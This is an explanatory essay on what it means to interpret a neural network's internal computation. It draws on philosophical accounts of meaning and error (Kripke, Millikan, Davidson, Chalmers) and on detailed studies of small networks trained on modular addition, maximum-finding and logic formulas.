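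Researchers can settle many similar questions about networks. If a neuron responds to photographs of cats, for example, an image of a cat with an elephant's skin will help show whether it responds to their shape or their fur. But images can't show whether the neuron represents cats or undetached parts of cats, because every image that contains one contains the other. Changing the neuron doesn't help either, since both readings predict the same effect.

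Errors raise a different difficulty, which Saul Kripke developed in 1982 from his reading of Wittgenstein. He defined "quus" as a function that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. He then asked what makes it true that someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 meant plus and not quus.

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly, except that it fails to carry when both end in 9, so it answers 38 for 19 + 29. It could be adding badly, or it could be perfectly computing a function that differs from addition in these cases. Its weights determine every answer it will give, but they don't determine which answers are mistakes.

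Looking inside the network may not settle which function it computes. Suppose one neuron carries the 1 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and another silences it when both digits are 9. It would be natural to say that the network adds and the second neuron interferes. But the second neuron is as much a part of the network as the first, so someone could also describe the pair as working without error to compute a function that omits the carry when both digits are 9.

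### Simplicity

One remedy is to prefer the simplest reading. This rules out quus, Putnam's "r₁ or r₃" and most nonlinear alignments, which are complicated enough to contain the algorithm themselves.

Simple readings may also be more likely to be true. D'Avila Garcez and Odense note that many researchers believe training favours less complicated functions. The pair propose measuring a function's complexity by the length of the shortest set of sentences that specifies it. For example, a network that gives every label to every image needs one sentence per label, while an irregular one may need a separate sentence for each image. Even if training does favour simple functions, it doesn't follow that the network computes them in simple steps, or that its variables relate simply to its neurons.

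Simplicity also depends on the language of description. If "quus" were a basic word and "plus" were not, addition would need the longer definition. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, but in a small network that number could exceed the difference in length between the descriptions of two readings. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation with one more neuron than its rival is not obviously wrong, and in their experiments more than one explanation remained after they applied a simplicity criterion.

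Another question is how much accuracy to give up for a simpler alignment. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an earlier debate about probes, which can also become flexible enough to learn a task themselves. Researchers tried limiting how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it, but they never agreed on a solution. The description-length criterion of Gauderis and colleagues measures both accuracy and simplicity in bits, so they can at least be compared. But the criterion does not help with the network that answers 38. "Addition, with these exceptions" describes that network's behaviour briefly and exactly, but leaves open whether the exceptions are errors.

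### Use inside the network

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input only if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

Suppose some activations in a language model seem to represent whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Probing can test whether the activations carry this information, and ablation can test whether the model uses it. To test for misrepresentation, researchers can make the activations indicate "plural" when the subject is singular and see whether the model chooses a plural verb. Claude made an error of this kind when Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" and it answered 6, the number of legs an ant has.

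These conditions rule out information that a network contains but ignores. They would also resolve some of the ambiguity in the XOR network, since later neurons may depend on whether an activation is above 0 but not on whether it is above 1. They are less effective against flexible alignments, because an interchange intervention already tests whether the network uses the information. The false account of the OR neuron passes this test, and a parasite feature may pass it too.

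Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute about interventions that may work only by activating a dormant pathway. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. That is a good answer for someone who wants control, but not for someone who wants to know how the network normally works.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, doubts that a network's use of an internal pattern is enough to give that pattern meaning. He distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI research, a representation is an internal pattern with an identifiable effect on behaviour. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a representation corresponds to something in the world. Duede accepts that a trained network as a whole represents its subject, since its inputs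 and outputs stand for measurable things. But he finds no good general reason to think that individual units or layers stand for particular aspects of that subject.

Duede compares neural networks to lattice gas models, which reproduce a fluid's large-scale flow by simulating it on a grid. The points of the grid correspond to regions of the fluid, but the lines between them correspond to nothing in it. In a simple linear regression, by contrast, nearly every variable stands for something. If Duede is right, looking for the correct meaning of a hidden neuron may be like asking which part of the fluid a line in the grid represents. Experiments like the spider swap are evidence that some directions in some models do stand for something, since the effect of the swap depends on a fact about spiders and ants. They don't show that most of a network's activations do.

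### What training selected

Teleosemantics, which philosophers such as Ruth Millikan developed for animals, explains meaning by history. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood is why they survived in evolution, so a heart that stops has failed at its function. In the same way, an internal state is supposed to indicate whatever it was useful for the animal's ancestors to detect.

For networks, training takes the place of evolution. If the training labels were sums, then the network's function is to add, and 38 is a mistake. This is the most direct answer to the problem of error. It also rules out Searle's wall, because nothing selected the wall for word processing.

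But selection can leave a function vague. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, most of which are flies in the places where frogs evolved. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's visual system represents flies, food or small dark things, since detecting any of these would have helped. Similarly, in the network that learned to spot skin cancer from doctors' ink marks, the relevant activation could be correctly representing ink or incorrectly representing cancer.

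Training data can also fail to settle which answer is right. If no training example had two numbers ending in 9, the network's answers would have matched every label. To call 38 a mistake, we then have to say that the labels were examples of addition and not of the odd function, which raises Kripke's question again. We could appeal to what the builders intended, but then the meaning depends on people outside the network.

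Two networks with identical weights would behave identically, but teleosemantics could still assign them different meanings if their histories differed. Philosophers who want to know what counts as an error may accept this, but the difference doesn't help engineers predict a network's behaviour.

### Making sense of the whole system

David Chalmers (2025) recommends what he calls propositional interpretability, which means interpreting AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or having the goal of winning a game. One aim is a "thought log" that would record a system's attitudes over time. Chalmers draws on radical interpretation, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed for people. In radical interpretation, an interpreter tries to assign beliefs and desires that make a person's behaviour as a whole reasonable, given what that person has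 seen.

Considering the whole system can help an interpreter distinguish a mistake from a different meaning. Suppose a language model answers 38 for 19 + 29 but also gives 18 for 9 + 9, explains correctly how to carry, and corrects its answer when asked to show its working. It makes much more sense to say that the model made a mistake than that it meant a different function. This evidence isn't available for a small network that only outputs sums. An interpreter who chose the interpretation that made that network right as often as possible would have to conclude that it never makes mistakes.

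Beliefs and desires can also compensate for each other. Suppose a system will pay up to 8 units for a ticket that may win a prize. It might give itself an 80% chance of winning and value the prize at 10, or give itself a 40% chance and value it at 20, since

0.8 × 10 = 0.4 × 20 = 8

We can use the system's other choices to tell these interpretations apart, but only if we assume that it values the prize consistently. Language models are not always consistent, and some tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas whatever the wording. We could look for unusual beliefs that would make such answers reasonable, or accept that the models were partly irrational, but the method gives no rule for how much irrationality to accept. Evidence from inside the model might help, as Chalmers hopes, but researchers then need to know which activations carry the beliefs.

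### Variables that learners share

People who speak the same language mostly agree about what its words refer to, and children often learn a new word from a few examples. This suggests that people share a fairly small set of possible meanings before they hear the word. John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to describe mathematically which variables different learners would share. They call these variables natural latents.

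A natural latent L summarises what several observations X₁, …, Xₙ have in common. It meets two conditions, at least approximately:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × … × P(Xₙ | L)

L can be recovered even if we drop any one of the observations

The bias of a coin is an example of a natural latent. Once we know the bias, seeing one toss doesn't help us predict the others, and we can estimate the bias well from 1,000 tosses even if we lose one of them. The result of the seventh toss is not a natural latent, because we can't recover it from the other tosses. If two learners make the same predictions and each has a natural latent for the same observations, then each latent approximately determines the other.

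This rules out arbitrary variables like "r₁ or r₃" without relying on how long they take to describe. In Quine's rabbit example, if "a rabbit is present" and "an undetached rabbit part is present" always have the same truth value, each determines the other, so choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. As Quine would reply, "rabbit" and "rabbit part" still refer to different things, but the difference doesn't affect what anyone can predict about the network.

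The theorem assumes that the learners make the same predictions about the same observations. A network and a person may disagree most in the cases where someone wants an interpretation, such as when the network misclassifies a photograph. The evidence that separately trained networks develop similar representations is also unsettled.

Even if a variable is shared, a particular network might not use it, so researchers would still need interventions to check. The network might instead rely on a variable that no person shares, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call an alien concept. A search for only shared variables would miss it, even if most of the network's behaviour depended on it.

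## What happens with networks small enough to analyse completely?

Experiments and theorems about trained networks have come closest to each other on modular addition. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus, so with a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. The right answer is easy to work out, and there are few enough possible inputs to test them all.

### Adding angles

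In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly learned to answer those too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

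The network gives each possible answer a score and chooses the highest. Nanda and colleagues worked out how it calculates the scores. With a modulus of 7, the method would go like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, with a seventh of a full turn (51.4°) for each step. The angle for 5 is 257.1° and the angle for 4 is 205.7°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 462.9°, which points the same way as 102.9°, the angle for 2.
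3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2π(9 − c)/7), which is highest when c is 2.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It also repeats the calculation at several frequencies, which are the number of times the wave goes round as the numbers run from 0 to the modulus. Here are the scores at frequency 1 and frequency 2:

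| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60. The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

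### Weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies in the weights first. The table of weights that turns the last neurons' activations into scores was a sum of sines and cosines at those frequencies, apart from a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size.

The activations fitted the same account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. When the researchers combined the activations as the output weights do, cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the results.

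Ablations then showed that the network uses these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. This is good evidence that the network uses the waves to do the task, but it also means that the formula doesn't describe the network perfectly, since the formula does the task better. A weighted sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variation in the scores, and the remaining 5% apparently makes the network slightly less accurate.

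Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the network would have done at earlier points in training with only the five frequencies, and without them. The method began to form after about 1,400 passes, while performance on unfamiliar pairs improved suddenly only after about 9,400, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Tests of behaviour alone would have shown no progress in between. But the measurements required knowing the final frequencies, so researchers could not have used them to predict when the improvement would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

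### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and reported a second method. They called the method that adds angles the clock. The pizza method instead places both numbers on a circle and finds the point midway between them. Here are four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
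|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 5 and 4 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

The two directions are opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line. A network can find the nearest line using only absolute values, which neurons can easily compute because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide.

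The pizza method has trouble with numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, such as 3 and 6, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Its scores therefore depend on the difference between the inputs. At frequency 1, with modulus p,

clock score = cos(2π(a + b − c)/p)

pizza score = |cos(π(a − b)/p)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/p)

Zhong and colleagues turned this contrast into two measurements. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the first number's embedding and in the second's. The responses should be the same if the network uses only the midpoint. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the difference between the inputs, as it does for a pizza. They compared a network whose attention was fixed with one that learned where to attend:

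| | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The fixed-attention network therefore appeared to use the pizza algorithm, and the other network the clock algorithm. In a more direct test, the researchers kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embeddings. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula 75%.

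Networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza method to the clock method as the strength of attention was varied gradually. If the two methods really are different, this is a clear example of networks that learn the same function from the same data but compute it by different steps.

Neither method covers most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, had circular embeddings by their strict criterion. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

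### One scheme or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are both versions of one scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number by its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

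This does not work for 59 or 113, which are prime, but waves can narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table of scores for 5 + 4, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both.

McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network's neurons follow such waves, the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four random frequencies are enough for the right answer to lead by more than a tenth of the maximum score at least half the time. For a modulus of a million, twelve are enough. The proof assumes that neurons follow these waves, so they tested the assumption on networks with one to four layers. Across many training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. The number of frequencies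 also grew roughly as predicted.

This does not refute Zhong and colleagues, because clocks and pizzas could be different implementations of the same scheme. McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. Any two methods for the same task become one under a sufficiently abstract description, such as "adds modulo 59". The scheme is more informative than that because it predicts how many frequencies a network will use.

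In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a largely overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues more strongly that the clock does not occur naturally at all. They assumed that each first-layer neuron's input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and that the two waves' starting points vary in the same way. From these assumptions, they proved that neurons sharing a frequency form either a disc, which is the pizza's set of midpoints, or a torus, which keeps the two angles separate, and cannot form the clock's circle.

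Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked these assumptions on hundreds of networks. They also took a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined a group of its first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc.

That result is hard to reconcile with a pure clock, but the two kinds of network are not identical either. Using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of results, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that fixed and learned attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart in how neurons' waves lined up, but 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity. The most different designs in the study were 1.35 apart in gradient symmetricity. The team notes that gradient symmetricity does not always separate fixed from learned attention. It also found that a few neurons in learned-attention networks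 have an extra wave in a + b, which suggests that attention does a little of the clock's multiplication. Both kinds of network seem to start with a mostly pizza-like representation, but the evidence does not show that they process it in exactly the same way.

### Does training have to produce waves?

The theorems about frequencies and discs start from neurons that already follow waves. Other researchers have tried to prove that training produces them.

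One reason to expect waves is the symmetry of modular addition, in which adding 1 to either input always moves the answer by one step. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show that the statistics of the training data share this symmetry, and that a two-layer network therefore learns each frequency almost independently. The months form a circle in word embeddings for a similar reason. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. For a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that the network learns the strongest frequencies first, much as the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied learn the strongest distinctions first.

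These results do not cover every case. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) accepts that waves appear, but proves that training need not make a single neuron specialise in one frequency. Researchers therefore still have to measure whether the neurons in a particular network specialise in this way. McCracken and colleagues do not know why some networks use every possible frequency while others, with an extra layer or learned embeddings, use only a few.

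### Turning an interpretation into a proof

An interpretation of a network can also help prove how accurate the network is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

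Gross and colleagues first studied one network with the usual experimental methods. They found that it gives more attention to larger numbers, multiplying the attention by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies what it attends to. They used this interpretation to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each network in their study.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input and needs no interpretation. A shorter one uses the way attention mixes its inputs. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four, so nobody has to check those. An even shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of each number. Wherever the interpretation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case.

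| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Accuracy is the same in every row because the networks are the same. The guarantee falls because the proofs rely on approximations that do not hold exactly for them.

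A proof of a network's accuracy is better evidence that someone understands the network when it is both short and tight, because something has to justify skipping so many cases. Checking every input gives the tightest guarantee but requires no understanding, and neither does a short proof that accuracy is at least 0%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to assess how simple and how accurate an explanation is. A wrong interpretation can lead to a low guarantee but not a false one. The method should also discourage alignments so flexible that they do the network's computing for it, since checking that extra computation would make the proof longer.

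But a low guarantee can have other causes. Without one algebraic trick for combining worst cases, the proof in the last row would guarantee only 34.9%, although the interpretation and the number of calculations would be about the same. Comparing networks under the same kind of proof gives better evidence. The guarantees tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the interpretation.

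Small errors are a bigger obstacle, because a proof has to add up their worst cases. Suppose the right answer leads by 1, and each unexplained part of a network could reduce the lead by up to 0.3. The right answer must still win with three such parts, but four could reduce the lead by 1.2, so the proof fails even if the errors nearly always cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several tables of weights separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that researchers might have to accept arguments about typical cases instead of worst-case proofs.

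### Reading logic from the signs of weights

Nanda et al. and Gross et al. ran their networks to find out how they worked. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) try to read the computation directly from the weights, mainly from whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. They study networks that learn formulas of propositional logic.

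Suppose a network has to determine whether "x₁ and x₂" or "x₃ and x₄" is true, where 1 means true, and its weights have these signs:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | + | + | + | + |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | + | + |

The columns for x₁ and x₂ are identical, which suggests that the network combines these inputs, and it seems to combine x₃ and x₄ in the same way. Adler and colleagues call such a shared column pattern a feature channel code. Let the positive weights be 1 and each neuron's constant be −1. If only x₁ and x₂ are true, neurons 1 and 2 both output max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If only x₁ and x₃ are true, neuron 2 still outputs 1 but the others output 0. Neuron 2's output alone is therefore ambiguous, but the next layer can resolve the ambiguity by requiring a total output of at least 2.

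These codes appeared in trained networks much more often than chance would produce, and in some cases the whole computation was recovered from the weights. The codes may also explain why accuracy breaks down on longer formulas, since only so many codes fit into a given number of neurons without overlapping too much.

The formula in the weights may differ from the one that generated the training data. When Adler and colleagues trained a network on formulas like "(A or B) and (C or D)", it learned an equivalent form, which checks whether A and B are both false or C and D are both false. Reading either formula from the weights also requires knowing that 1 means true. Most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, and they describe their work on more complex ones as preliminary. They speculate that an approximate form of this logic is central to much larger networks.

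### Why language may be different

In all of these studies, the researchers could say exactly what the right answer was. Nanda and colleagues could recognise a pattern of sines and cosines as addition because mathematicians already knew the identities. Gross and colleagues could state their theorem because "the largest of four numbers" is precisely defined. Nobody has a similar definition of a good summary of a novel or a picture of a cat. A proof about a language model would have to concern a narrower property that people can define, such as whether the model closes its brackets.

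Modular addition is unusually regular, whereas language reflects many of the particular facts about the world that Lillicrap and Kording think cannot be compressed. A language model also performs many tasks with the same weights. Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on one task.

Some of the findings may still carry over to parts of a language model. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites studies that found similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic, a task with a known mathematical description. But even a complete description of the task does not make a network easy to interpret. The report that the first layer of Zhong and colleagues' clock network contains the pizza algorithm came two and a half years after the network was published.
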